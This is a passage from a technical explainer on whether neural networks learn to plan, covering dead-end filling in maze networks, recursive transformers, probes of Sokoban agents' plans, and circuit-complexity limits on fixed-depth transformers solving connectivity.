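| **1** | open | open | open | filled in round 2 | filled in round 1 |
| **2** | open | wall | open | wall | wall |
| **3** | start | wall | open | open | goal |

At first, only E1 meets the condition, because its one open neighbour is D1. Filling E1 leaves D1 with one open neighbour, C1, so D1 is filled in the second round. C1 still has two open neighbours, B1 and C2, so the process stops. The remaining squares form the path A3, A2, A1, B1, C1, C2, C3, D3, E3.

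The method removes squares that cannot be on the path, and since the maze has only one route, only that route remains. Each decision depends on one square and its neighbours, so a convolution can easily carry out the rule. Larger mazes have longer dead ends and need more rounds, so the method also benefits from extra time. Yet it never represents alternative routes, estimates how good a route is, or selects between routes.

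If E2 were open instead of a wall, two routes of equal length would lead from C1 to the goal, one through D1, E1 and E2 and the other through C2, C3 and D3. Every open square between the start and the goal would then have at least two open neighbours, so the rule would fill nothing and all 12 open squares would count as "path". Either route would be a correct answer, but the method has no way to select one. The Sokoban agent also erases dead ends, but it can select one route through its winner-takes-all mechanism.

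Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and compared the results with DT-Net's. The answers were identical in 98.8% of cases, including wrong answers. This is strong evidence that DT-Net fills dead ends, because a network using another method would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. The FAR AI post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reached the same conclusion.

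DT-Net does not match dead-end filling completely. All 143,000 comparisons used starts with a single exit. If the start in the example moves to C1, which has three exits, dead-end filling still finds the path, whereas DT-Net fails on more than a quarter of such mazes. DT-Net also recovered when Bansal and colleagues gave it the activations from another maze. A procedure that only removed squares could not have done so, because some of the squares it needed would already have been gone, so DT-Net must also be able to restore squares.

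These results weaken a common argument in research on learned search, which treats behavior that fits search as evidence of search. DT-Net improves when it runs longer, extrapolates to mazes a hundred times larger in area, and shows several open routes that narrow to one. Search would explain all three behaviors, but dead-end filling also produces them without any search. A partial answer with two routes may look as if the network is comparing them, when it has only not yet filled the second one.

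Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures may be a case of goal misgeneralization, as in Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example. Finding the shortest path and removing all dead ends give the same answer on every training maze. But DT-Net removes dead ends without comparing ways to do it, so it is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap than to a mesa-optimizer.

Adding loops to the training mazes helped only partly. Opening just 1% of the walls sharply raised overall accuracy, which might mean the networks had switched to a different method. But as the share of open walls increased, the new networks got worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their answers to any known algorithm.

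### Answers that settle while activations do not

Bansal and colleagues attributed their networks' success to convergence to a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged. Knutson and colleagues tested this explanation by recording DT-Net's activations from iteration 3,001 to 3,400. On 9 by 9 mazes, only 15 of 100 runs had reached a fixed point. On mazes of 29 by 29 and larger, none had. In at least 95% of those runs, the activations alternated between two states, and in most of the others they alternated between two loops of states. These repeating patterns are called limit cycles.

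DT-Net solved every maze despite its cycles, because the final layers can turn different activations into the same answer. Suppose the state consists of two numbers and the final layers use only the first. A state that alternates between (1, 5) and (1, −5) never settles, but the answer is always 1. PI-Net, by contrast, always reached a fixed point but still made mistakes on large mazes.

A common rule for deciding when to stop is to end the computation once the activations barely change, but a network in a limit cycle would never meet that condition. Limit cycles also show that continued changes in a network's activations are not evidence that it is still working on the problem.

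### Small recursive transformers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) returned to the same idea with transformers in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Their model, HRM, has 27 million weights, which is tiny by the standards of language models. It reads the whole puzzle grid, with attention across all of it, and fills in the whole answer at once. It has two blocks of four layers, and each block has its own state. In each segment, the model runs the low-level block twice and the high-level block once, then repeats that sequence, for a total of 24 layers. It runs up to 16 segments, each starting from the state the last one left, for an effective depth of up to 384 layers.

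Deep supervision compares the model's answer with the correct one after every segment and adjusts the weights each time. Like the progressive loss, it trains the model to improve whatever state it has reached.

Maze-Hard uses 30-by-30 mazes whose shortest path is longer than 110 steps. After training on 1,000 of them, HRM found the shortest path in 74.5% of new mazes, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer of the same size solved none. This comparison is less informative than the table for deep-thinking networks because the two models differ in both weight sharing and effective depth (384 layers for HRM, 8 for the transformer).

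In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) solved 85.3% of the same mazes with a simpler design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million weights in a single two-layer block. The block updates a scratch state several times, uses it to update the current answer, and then repeats the process. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the two-layer block solved 87.4%, while a four-layer block run fewer times, for a similar effective depth, solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the smaller block is less prone to memorizing the 1,000 training examples, but offers no theory of why recursion helps so much. The version that did best on Sudoku has no attention and solved no mazes.

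Both models were trained and tested on mazes of the same size, so their scores are not evidence of extrapolation to other sizes. In any of these mazes that has loops, dead-end filling alone would not be enough, because it can leave several routes open and the task is to find the shortest.

ARC Prize is the organisation behind ARC-AGI, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Its report *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) tests which parts of HRM matter through ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time. Replacing the two-level recursion inside each segment with a single ordinary pass lowered accuracy only from 39.0% to 35.7%, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary. Deep supervision across segments had raised it from 19% to 39%. The benefit of repetition therefore comes mainly from the plain outer loop,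 and the hierarchy in the model's name contributes little.

Even the outer loop may add less accuracy at run time than its length suggests. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM reaches most of its final accuracy on that benchmark at the first recursion step. The model also scored zero without the correct identifier for each puzzle, which suggests that it relies heavily on what it learned about individual puzzles in training.

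### What their iterations do

Wang and colleagues converted HRM's intermediate states into answers and watched how the answers developed. On mazes, the model appeared to explore several paths at once, drop the blocked or inefficient ones, and refine what was left. They presented this as a first impression. It needs support from other evidence, because the squares that dead-end filling leaves unfilled can also look like explored paths.

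Two later studies found that these networks make most of their progress on a maze early. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, found that the states of HRM and TRM change most at the first step, and that the answer then already contains much of the route. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM's maze solutions largely stabilize after the first update. One segment of HRM still applies 24 layers, so the route does not appear in a single step of computation, but most of the 384 layers seem to add little on a typical maze.

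Miyanishi and Morimura also disturbed the activations at a single square and measured how far the effect spread. In the state that holds TRM's answer, 58% of the resulting change stayed within one step along the path, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. In HRM the figure was 37%. Repeated updates then spread these local changes across the grid. Both the Sokoban agent's planning and dead-end filling work through local updates, so we can't tell from this finding whether the models compare routes.

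On Sudoku the iterations matter more. Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment. But in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that on single puzzles the error usually stays level for many segments and then drops to zero almost at once. In other cases the model settles into a stable state with a wrong answer and never leaves it. The model, which was trained only on very hard puzzles, sometimes fails on a puzzle with one empty cell. Wrong stable states also occur on mazes, though less often.

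Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" rather than reasoning. They raised its Sudoku accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9% by adding easier puzzles to its training, giving it each puzzle in several equivalent forms, running several saved versions of the model, and taking a majority vote. Generating several candidates and selecting one are parts of search, and the researchers had to supply both from outside the network.

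Rodrigues and Kang ran the tests most similar to those that located plans in the Sokoban agent. When they replaced HRM's low-level state with the state from a different maze, from the fifth segment onwards, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points. That state therefore carries much of the unfinished route. Probes on the activations also predicted whether the model's path was valid with over 90% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions did no more damage than removing random ones. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, adding a probe's direction to the activations redirected the agent far more reliably than adding a random one.

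The tests may partly explain the difference. Whether a path is valid depends on the finished answer, so the model may not need that information while it constructs the path. Removing one direction also has little effect if the network stores the same information in many others, and Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM's computation is spread widely across its activations. On Sudoku, they found that a transformer with one repeated block and a single state did slightly better than HRM, which agrees with the ARC Prize result that the hierarchy is not essential. Nobody has yet explained how either model finds a path through a maze at the level of individual kernels or attention heads.

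## Does the plan disappear when recurrence is removed?

The Sokoban agents in which researchers found plans all keep their activations from one move to the next, and the main agent also runs its layers three times before each move. Two groups tested whether the plans depend on this recurrence by training networks without it on the same levels and probing them in the same way. Both could read plans from the activations. But a network without recurrence cannot use extra time, and in the one comparison with published solve rates, such a network solved fewer difficult levels than the recurrent agent.

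### A network that starts afresh at every move

Both groups used a residual network, or ResNet, a common design in image recognition. Its convolutional layers come in blocks, and each block adds the result of its layers to the activations it received. In the simplest version, block *k* turns activations *h* into *h* + *f*ₖ(*h*). A block can therefore leave most of a half-finished plan unchanged and correct a few squares, much as a recurrent agent can with another tick. But each block has its own weights, and the network runs through the blocks only once per move and keeps nothing for the next move.

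Guez and colleagues thought that a network without recurrence could in principle carry out a step-by-step procedure within a single move. The best one they trained solved 96% of ordinary levels after a billion training steps, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3). It learned far more slowly at first. After 20 million steps, it solved 14% of levels, while the DRC solved 80%.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet of the same design alongside their recurrent agent. It has nine blocks of three convolutions, so it applies 27 in sequence before each move. DRC(3,3) reaches 27 recurrent layers only at its third move. The ResNet has 3.07 million weights, and DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million. The table gives the percentage of levels each network solved at four points in training.

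| Training steps | ResNet, ordinary levels | DRC(3,3), ordinary levels | ResNet, medium levels | DRC(3,3), medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8 | 95.4 | 18.6 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 93.1 | 97.9 | 39.7 | 66.6 |
| 1 billion | 95.4 | 99.2 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 97.9 | 99.3 | 59.4 | 76.6 |

At the end of training, the ResNet was only 1.4 percentage points behind the DRC on ordinary levels but 17.2 points behind on medium ones. Slower learning explains part of the gap on medium levels. That gap had been 29.3 points after 100 million steps, and the ResNet was still improving faster than the DRC when training ended. The ResNet at two billion steps solved the same share of ordinary levels as the DRC at 500 million, but it solved 59.4% of medium levels while the DRC solved 66.6%, a difference of about seven points.

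Success on ordinary levels is weak evidence of planning. To create the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained an agent with a single recurrent layer and erased its state before every move. This agent had almost no room for a long computation, yet it solved about 95% of ordinary levels. The medium set consists of levels it failed to solve in ten attempts. The FAR.AI ResNet also has no memory, but it solved more than half of the medium levels. Its many additional layers probably account for much of the difference, although it also has more weights.

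### Reading a plan without a memory

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a box-direction probe on the ResNet. Its F1 score was 84.5%, compared with 86.4% for DRC(3,3). It predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, compared with more than 90% for DRC(3,3).

These scores are close, but the two tests differed in ways that probably favoured the ResNet. Its probe used medium levels and received 1,024 numbers, taken from all the blocks, while the DRC's probe used hard levels and received 192. The results show that the ResNet's activations contain a good deal of information about distant moves, but they can't show that its plans are as good as the recurrent agent's.

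The ResNet's plan is also spread over more of the network. Probes on single layers improved over the first four layers and reached at most 63.9%, far below the score for all layers together. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan. In the DRC that Bush and colleagues studied, probes did about equally well on each of the three layers. The reason may be that reuse forces a network to keep its plan in a consistent format, since a recurrent layer has to read its own earlier output. A ResNet layer only has to produce output the next layer can use.

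Unlike the DRC's plans, the ResNet's did not improve from move to move. The ResNet has to recompute its whole plan at every move, so a long route will succeed only if the new plan is usually consistent with the old one. Every push makes this easier because it leaves less to plan and, in a sense, stores some of the agent's progress in the board position.

Showing the ResNet the same board again produces exactly the same activations, so thinking steps do nothing. Walking in a circle can't help either, because the network retains nothing from the earlier computation when the agent returns to the same position. If the agent always takes the move the network rates highest, it will repeat the circle forever.

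Taufeeque and colleagues call the ResNet's plan causal in their introduction, but they describe only probes in their account of the experiment. The evidence that plans drive behaviour in a non-recurrent Sokoban agent comes from Bush and colleagues.

### Plans that develop from layer to layer

Bush and colleagues trained a deeper ResNet, with 24 blocks of two convolutions each, for the same 250 million steps as their main agent. They used probes that read only one square at one layer. Probe accuracy peaked at about layer 10 for box movements and about layer 16 for the agent's own movements, then fell. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes how to move the boxes and then where the agent has to walk.

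They also drew the box plans at each of the first ten layers for the opening position of four levels. In one level, the first layer sent both boxes on the left to the same target. Only that target was feasible for the upper box, and later layers sent the lower box to a target further away. The network seemed to extend paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. By the tenth layer, its plan solved two of the four levels.

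These drawings resemble those of the recurrent agent, but they are weaker evidence of search than the later work on the DRC's weights, which traced how one route suppresses another. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of a ResNet's weights, so the ResNet may revise plans by a different mechanism.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues repeated their interventions on the handcrafted levels with a short and a long route. They had to multiply the added vectors by four. Interventions at the first layer were then very successful at sending both agents and boxes along the long route. At later layers, the agent remained easier to redirect than a box, which fits the idea that the network settles the box plan first.

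Intervening at the first layer worked surprisingly well, given that the probes were more accurate at later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the first layer forms an initial plan, which is easy to change before the other layers refine it. The added vectors may instead have changed the network's representation of the board, for example by making the short route look blocked. In that case, the intervention would show that the network can plan around obstacles, but not that the researchers had edited a plan. Bush and colleagues call their ResNet results preliminary.

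### Stacking layers or repeating them

The ResNet differs from DRC(3,3) in several ways, including its size, type of layer and lack of memory. Other versions of the DRC allow a cleaner comparison. DRC(9,1) has nine different layers and runs through them once per move, while DRC(1,9) has one layer and runs it nine times. Like DRC(3,3), both take nine sequential steps before each move and keep their state between moves.

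Bush and colleagues trained these two versions for 100 million steps. Their DRC(3,3) solved 97.3% of ordinary levels, but they trained it for 250 million steps, so the table uses the FAR.AI agent after 100 million steps instead. The two groups' training procedures differed in some details, so small differences between their agents mean little. The last column gives the additional share of medium levels that each agent solved when given thinking steps.

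| Agent | Trained by | Ordinary levels solved after 100 million steps | Gain from thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 95.4% | 4.7% (six steps, measured after 2 billion training steps) |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | 94.2% | 5.3% (five steps) |
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | 84.9% | 0.8% (five steps) |
| ResNet | Taufeeque and colleagues | 87.8% | none possible |

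The agents' skill at Sokoban evidently does not come from repeating layers within a move. DRC(9,1) never repeats a layer within a move, yet it performs about as well as DRC(3,3) and gains just as much from thinking steps. DRC(1,9) repeats its layer most and performs worst. Guez and colleagues found the same pattern in longer training runs. Their DRC(9,1) learned slowly at first but reached a similar final score to DRC(3,3) on ordinary levels. When they trained both on medium levels for a billion steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94% and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%.

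Bush and colleagues found plans in both of their versions. In DRC(9,1), box plans were clearest at layers 6 to 8 and agent plans at layers 8 and 9, so its layers specialize somewhat like the ResNet's. Interventions on DRC(9,1) also needed vectors four times the usual size, which suggests that larger vectors are needed because a network has many different layers, not because it lacks recurrence. As expected, DRC(9,1) took more moves than the other versions to complete a plan.

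The results for DRC(1,9) are harder to explain. Its plans became more accurate over the 45 extra ticks from five thinking steps, but it solved hardly any more levels. A single layer may be enough to extend and repair routes but not to handle whatever makes medium levels difficult, such as choosing the order in which to move the boxes. Short training could also have contributed, but it can't explain the contrast with DRC(9,1), which trained for just as long.

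The smallest version, DRC(1,1), has one layer and runs it once per move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it too has plans that improve with thinking steps, and that it walks in circles early in a level. Thinking steps removed six in ten of these circles. But a probe of its box plans reached only 72.3% on medium levels, and the probe predicted distant moves much less accurately than the next few. The ResNet's probe reached 84.5% on levels of the same difficulty, though it again had a larger input. The ResNet also solved more medium levels.

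Many layers therefore seem to matter more than recurrence for making a long plan, but only the recurrent agent can improve its plan by waiting. One reason for caution is that FAR.AI's training of DRC(1,1) was unstable and did not reproduce the learning curve that Guez and colleagues reported. However, the DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues trained also had trouble with unfamiliar levels. When they increased the number of boxes from four to seven, its success rate fell by 18.5%, compared with 3.5% for DRC(3,3).

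### Equal depth with shared or separate weights

The Sokoban comparisons suggest that a network can do without weight sharing as long as it has enough layers. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested this more directly on image recognition and mazes, by comparing pairs of networks that differed only in whether their blocks shared weights.

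The pairs performed almost identically. On a standard set of small photographs, a recurrent network with 12 million weights and an effective depth of 15 did about as well as a 15-layer network with 31 million weights. The group also trained and tested networks with effective depths from 8 to 44 on mazes of three sizes, up to 13 by 13. Deeper networks generally solved more mazes, and it made little difference whether the depth came from repetition or from new layers. The table gives the percentage of 9 by 9 mazes solved in one version of the experiment, where the networks used wider-spaced convolutions that carry information further at each layer.

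| Effective depth (layers) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 75.1 | 90.4 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Separate weights | 75.6 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 95.0 |

In the networks with ordinary convolutions, eight layers are enough for any square of a small maze to influence any other, and 12 are enough for a large maze. Accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers for all three sizes, so the additional layers must do further work on information that has already crossed the board.

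The group also trained simple classifiers on the networks' activations for the small photographs, taken after each of four blocks. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 90.6% across the blocks in the network with separate weights, and from 82.3% to 90.3% in the recurrent one. The two kinds of network made similar progress at each stage, but this does not show that they used the same method, since different methods can separate images equally well.

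These findings are compatible with Schwarzschild and colleagues' *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, because recurrent networks in that paper had an advantage at equal depth only on mazes larger than those used in training. The paper's odd-or-even task gave a similar result. After training on 32-digit strings, recurrent networks with an effective depth of 48 solved 35.2% of 40-digit strings, while networks with separate weights solved 22.8%.

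An invented example shows why the size of the test problems matters. Suppose every training corridor has at most six squares, and a network has eight layers. Five layers can mark the whole corridor, so training may turn the last three into layers that only tidy up the answer. The network can still solve corridors of six squares this way, but on a corridor of nine squares all eight layers would have to extend the path, and the last three don't. A recurrent network reuses the weights that extend the path at the start, so every repetition can add another square.

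Training thus does not require a network with separate weights to learn a procedure that keeps working beyond the training problems, even though its layers could hold one. Bush and colleagues' ResNet fits this explanation, since its layers are specialized and the later ones no longer improve the plan. The Sokoban results also come from boards the same size as the training boards, where the maze experiments suggest that weight sharing would help little. Taufeeque and colleagues tested only the recurrent agent on larger boards.

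### What the plan needs and what extra time needs

Of the four things recurrence can supply, only serial steps seem necessary for forming a plan. The ResNets never reuse a layer, keep no state between moves and do the same amount of computation for every board. They still form plans that reach far ahead and develop over successive layers.

The recurrent agent did much worse when researchers removed the memory from its path channels, but it had learned to rely on that memory. The ResNet never had a memory, so it learned to do more of the computation within each move. Its lower score on medium levels suggests that memory is useful, but a plan can exist without it.

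To benefit from extra time, a network also has to keep its state, so that later computation can build on earlier results, and reuse layers that can improve a plan they have already worked on. DRC(9,1) shows that reusing the layers at the next thinking step is enough, without repeating them within a move. A network with both features may still gain very little, as happened with DRC(1,9) and with the LSTM that Guez and colleagues trained without a board-shaped layout.

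The ResNets still reuse weights across space, since their convolutions apply the same weights at every square. The LSTM with three layers and three ticks had the same repetition as the main agent but lacked this spatial reuse. It solved only 74% of ordinary levels after a billion steps, while the ResNet solved 96%. For Sokoban, a layout that matches the board appears to matter more than recurrence.

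### From a ResNet to a transformer

The ResNet results do not settle the question for transformers. A ResNet has a fixed depth and separate weights for each layer, as an ordinary transformer does. The main difference is that the ResNet's designers built in which squares are neighbours, while a transformer has to learn this. Attention can also carry information across the whole board in a single layer, so a transformer might not extend paths one square at a time.

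As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a transformer on Sokoban and then looked for plans with the same probes and interventions. *Looped Actor* (2026) uses a similar task, comparing agents that repeat their layers with other designs on Sokoban levels that take at most 15 moves. These levels are short (the median solution in the usual training set takes 30 moves), so they leave little room for the long plans researchers found in the DRC.

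The transformer closest in design to the Sokoban agents is the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied it in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). It has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine and change them square by square. But the Sokoban agents learned only from rewards, while this network learned from games played by a complete program that chooses each move with a hand-written search procedure (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). Signs of look-ahead in the network could therefore come from learning to imitate a search.

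## What can a transformer compute in one forward pass?

In a single forward pass, a fixed-depth transformer can take only as many serial steps as its layers allow. A rule that spreads one square at a time, like those in the Sokoban agents and maze networks, needs a step for every square of a route. A transformer can use fewer steps because attention can connect any two positions in one layer. It can join short stretches of a route into longer ones, doubling their length each time, so six rounds cover a route of 64 moves. A fixed number of layers is probably still too few for mazes of unlimited size, although the proof depends on an unproved conjecture.

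### Circuits with a fixed depth

Theorists describe this kind of parallel computation with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes in zeros and ones and outputs a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

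Each circuit accepts inputs of one length, so a method for mazes of every size corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each input length *n*. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such a family can solve when the circuits' size grows no faster than a polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³, and their depth stays below a fixed limit for all *n*. The class AC⁰ has the same definition without majority gates. Both definitions require that a simple procedure can generate all the circuits, since otherwise someone could build the right answer for each length into its circuit.

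For example, a single majority gate can check whether more than half the squares of a maze are walls, however large the maze is. Nobody knows how to build a constant-depth circuit that checks whether a path connects two squares. A circuit that follows the corridor rule needs one more level of gates for each step of the path, so its depth grows with the maze.

### Why fixed-depth transformers fall inside TC⁰

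A fixed-depth transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs, which come from several groups and include a 2023 version by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. The basic method is to replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. Most operations in a layer involve only a few short numbers, but attention's weighted average over other positions has to add up more numbers as the input gets longer. Majority gates can do this addition without increasing the circuit's depth.

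Suppose the circuit for one layer has a depth of 10 (an invented figure). A 32-layer transformer is then a circuit of depth 320, whether the input has 100 tokens or 100,000. A longer input adds gates at each level without increasing the depth.

The proof assumes that the number of bits used to store each value grows only in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. This is a natural choice because numbering *n* positions takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits for a million positions. If the number of bits doesn't grow at all, the transformer can't attend evenly to every position in a very long input, and it can solve only problems in AC⁰. Unlimited precision could make transformers much more powerful, but theorists generally regard it as unrealistic.

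### What is proved and what is conjectured

The limit matters only if some interesting problems lie outside TC⁰. The main candidate is graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between some of them. The problem is to decide whether a path leads from one given vertex to another. A maze is a graph whose vertices are the open squares, with links between neighbouring ones.

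Two larger classes, L and NL, help show how hard this problem is. L contains the problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This is enough to remember a few positions in a maze but not to mark every visited square. NL contains the problems that a program can solve with the same amount of memory if it can also guess the right choice at each step whenever one exists. Such a program can find its way through any maze, even one with one-way links, by remembering only its current square and guessing the correct turn each time.

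Connectivity with one-way links is NL-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NL. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NL. Connectivity with two-way links, as in an ordinary maze, is L-complete, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve that, they could solve everything in L. Sokoban positions form a graph with one-way links, since the player can't undo every push.

| Statement | Status |
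|---|---|
| Fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision solve only problems in TC⁰ | Proved |
| TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰ | Proved |
| L contains TC⁰, and NL contains L | Proved |
| TC⁰ is smaller than L | Conjectured |
| No fixed-depth transformer solves connectivity for mazes of every size | Follows if TC⁰ is smaller than L |
| No fixed-depth transformer solves it for every graph with one-way links | Follows if TC⁰ is smaller than NL |
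| Transformers whose depth grows with log *n* solve connectivity | Proved |

Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the relation between TC⁰ and L as open in August 2026. No one had even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

AI systems have since settled many old problems in complexity theory, but the major results of the autumn did not determine whether TC⁰ equals L. In October OpenAI published a proof that L equals RL and BPL, two classes that also allow random choices, according to *Open No More* (2026) on Computational Complexity, a blog by the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed within days, according to the blog's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). This result does not directly bear on the smaller class TC⁰. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which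 *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, so it does not separate TC⁰ from L either. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave it possible that TC⁰ equals L.

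Aaronson mentions that in the same months OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a plausible assumption on which theorists had long based conditional proofs. The limit on fixed-depth transformers is also conditional, because it assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than L, which most theorists expect but have not proved.

### A path of 64 steps in six rounds

Repeated doubling can check whether two squares are connected without most of the steps needed to follow a path square by square, because it keeps track of pairs of squares instead of single squares. Connectivity seems to need those steps because each square on a path depends on the one before.

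Take a corridor with the squares A, B, C, D and E. At first, the method records the pairs that are one step apart: A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. In the first round, it combines A–B with B–C to get A–C, and likewise finds B–D and C–E. In the second round, it combines A–C with C–E to get A–E. Each round doubles the distance covered, so the method has found all connections of up to two steps after one round, four after two rounds, and 64 after six. The corridor rule has to run 64 times to cover a path of 64 steps.

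In general, let *B*₀(*i*, *j*) be true if squares *i* and *j* are neighbours or are the same square. Each round then applies the rule

*B*ᵣ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if, for some square *k*, both *B*ᵣ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ᵣ(*k*, *j*) are true.

Doubling saves serial steps by doing much more work in parallel. On a board of 64 squares, the corridor rule stores one number per square. Doubling stores 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares and, in each round, tries 64 possible midpoints for every pair, or 262,144 combinations.

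Attention can carry out this method quickly, but a convolution cannot, because it reaches only neighbouring squares. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) relate transformers to a standard model of distributed computing, in which many machines with little memory work separately and exchange messages in rounds. They proved that a transformer can simulate each round with about one layer, and that the machines can simulate each layer with a constant number of rounds. An existing method for such machines therefore gives a transformer that solves connectivity with a number of layers proportional to log *D*, where *D* is the greatest distance between any two connected vertices.

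Their work also suggests that no method does much better than doubling. In both a single ring of 1,000 vertices and a pair of separate rings of 500, every vertex has two neighbours, so the two cases differ only over long distances. Theorists conjecture that machines of this kind need a number of rounds proportional to log *n* to tell them apart. If so, any transformer that is narrow compared with *D* needs a number of layers proportional to log *D*. This conjecture is different from the one that TC⁰ is smaller than L, so the two arguments for a limit rest on different assumptions.

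Doubling also works for following references through a text. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", and the most recent "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c". Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can follow *k* hops with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, or six layers for 16 hops.

Recurrent networks that read the text once from left to right do worse. For a fixed number of hops, they need either *k* layers or memory proportional to the length of the text. The letter such a network needs to store may depend on text that comes later. This weakness of recurrence along a sequence does not affect the Sokoban agents in the same way, because they receive the whole board again at every tick.

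### How many layers a board needs

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a construction with an exact number of layers. The input starts with a table that has one token for each pair of vertices, 1 if they are linked and 0 if not. Padding tokens follow the table. They carry no information but give the transformer extra positions to compute in. The last tokens specify the start and the goal.

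1. The first 17 layers prepare the computation. Most of them work out which pair or combination of vertices each token position stands for.
2. Two layers then carry out one round of doubling. In the first, the padding position for each combination (*i*, *k*, *j*) looks up whether *i* connects to *k* and whether *k* connects to *j*. In the second, the position for each pair (*i*, *j*) averages the results over all midpoints *k*. If the average is above zero, at least one midpoint works.
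3. These two layers repeat once for every round of doubling.
4. A final layer looks up the answer for the start and the goal.

For *n* vertices, the total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Merrill and Sabharwal simplify this to say that a transformer with *d* layers can solve connectivity for every graph with up to 2^((*d* − 20)/2) vertices. Their simplification assumes the worst case of rounding, so when *d* is even, the limit from the exact formula is twice as large.

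| Layers | Vertices, simplified rule | Vertices, exact count | Tokens needed for the graph in the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 128 | about 266,000 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 2,048 | about 1.07 billion |
| 80 | about 1.07 billion | about 2.15 billion | about 10²⁷ |

Here *n* is the number of vertices, not tokens. The table of links takes *n*² tokens and the padding takes *n*³. For a board of 64 squares, the table takes 4,096 tokens and the padding takes 262,144. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real model's maximum input, so the input for even this small board would be slightly too long. Larger graphs exceed the token limit long before they need more layers than the transformer has. Eighty layers would be enough for a graph with a billion vertices, but no computer could hold the input.

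The construction proves how slowly the required depth grows, but it doesn't realistically describe how a language model would solve a maze. Its input is a table of links followed by hundreds of thousands of blank tokens, which language models don't normally receive. Some of its attention heads also attend both forwards and backwards, whereas those in language models attend only backwards.

Other designs use far fewer tokens. Sanford and colleagues' construction takes a list of links as input, with two tokens per link. An open eight-by-eight board has 112 links between neighbouring squares, so its list has only 224 tokens. However, their proof assumes that each position can compute any function of its own activations, and it doesn't give an exact number of layers.

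If the size of the board is known in advance, a simple design needs only one token per square. The activations at each square include a list of 64 entries, one for every square on the board, marking which squares can be reached from there. In a single layer, attention can average the lists of all the squares already marked, and the feedforward part can turn every entry above zero into a 1. This doubles the path length that the lists cover, so six layers cover paths of up to 64 steps. A few more layers can read the board and give the answer. A larger board needs longer lists, which require wider activations and so a different model.

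On a board this small, a transformer could even use the slow method of extending the path by one square per layer. The shortest path between two of the 64 squares has at most 63 steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal mention a language model with 80 layers.

### What looping adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction repeats the same two layers, so it is a looped transformer whose number of loops depends on the size of the graph. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which problems such transformers can solve if they receive a polynomial number of padding tokens. The answer depends on how the number of loops grows with the input length *N* and whether numerical precision grows too.

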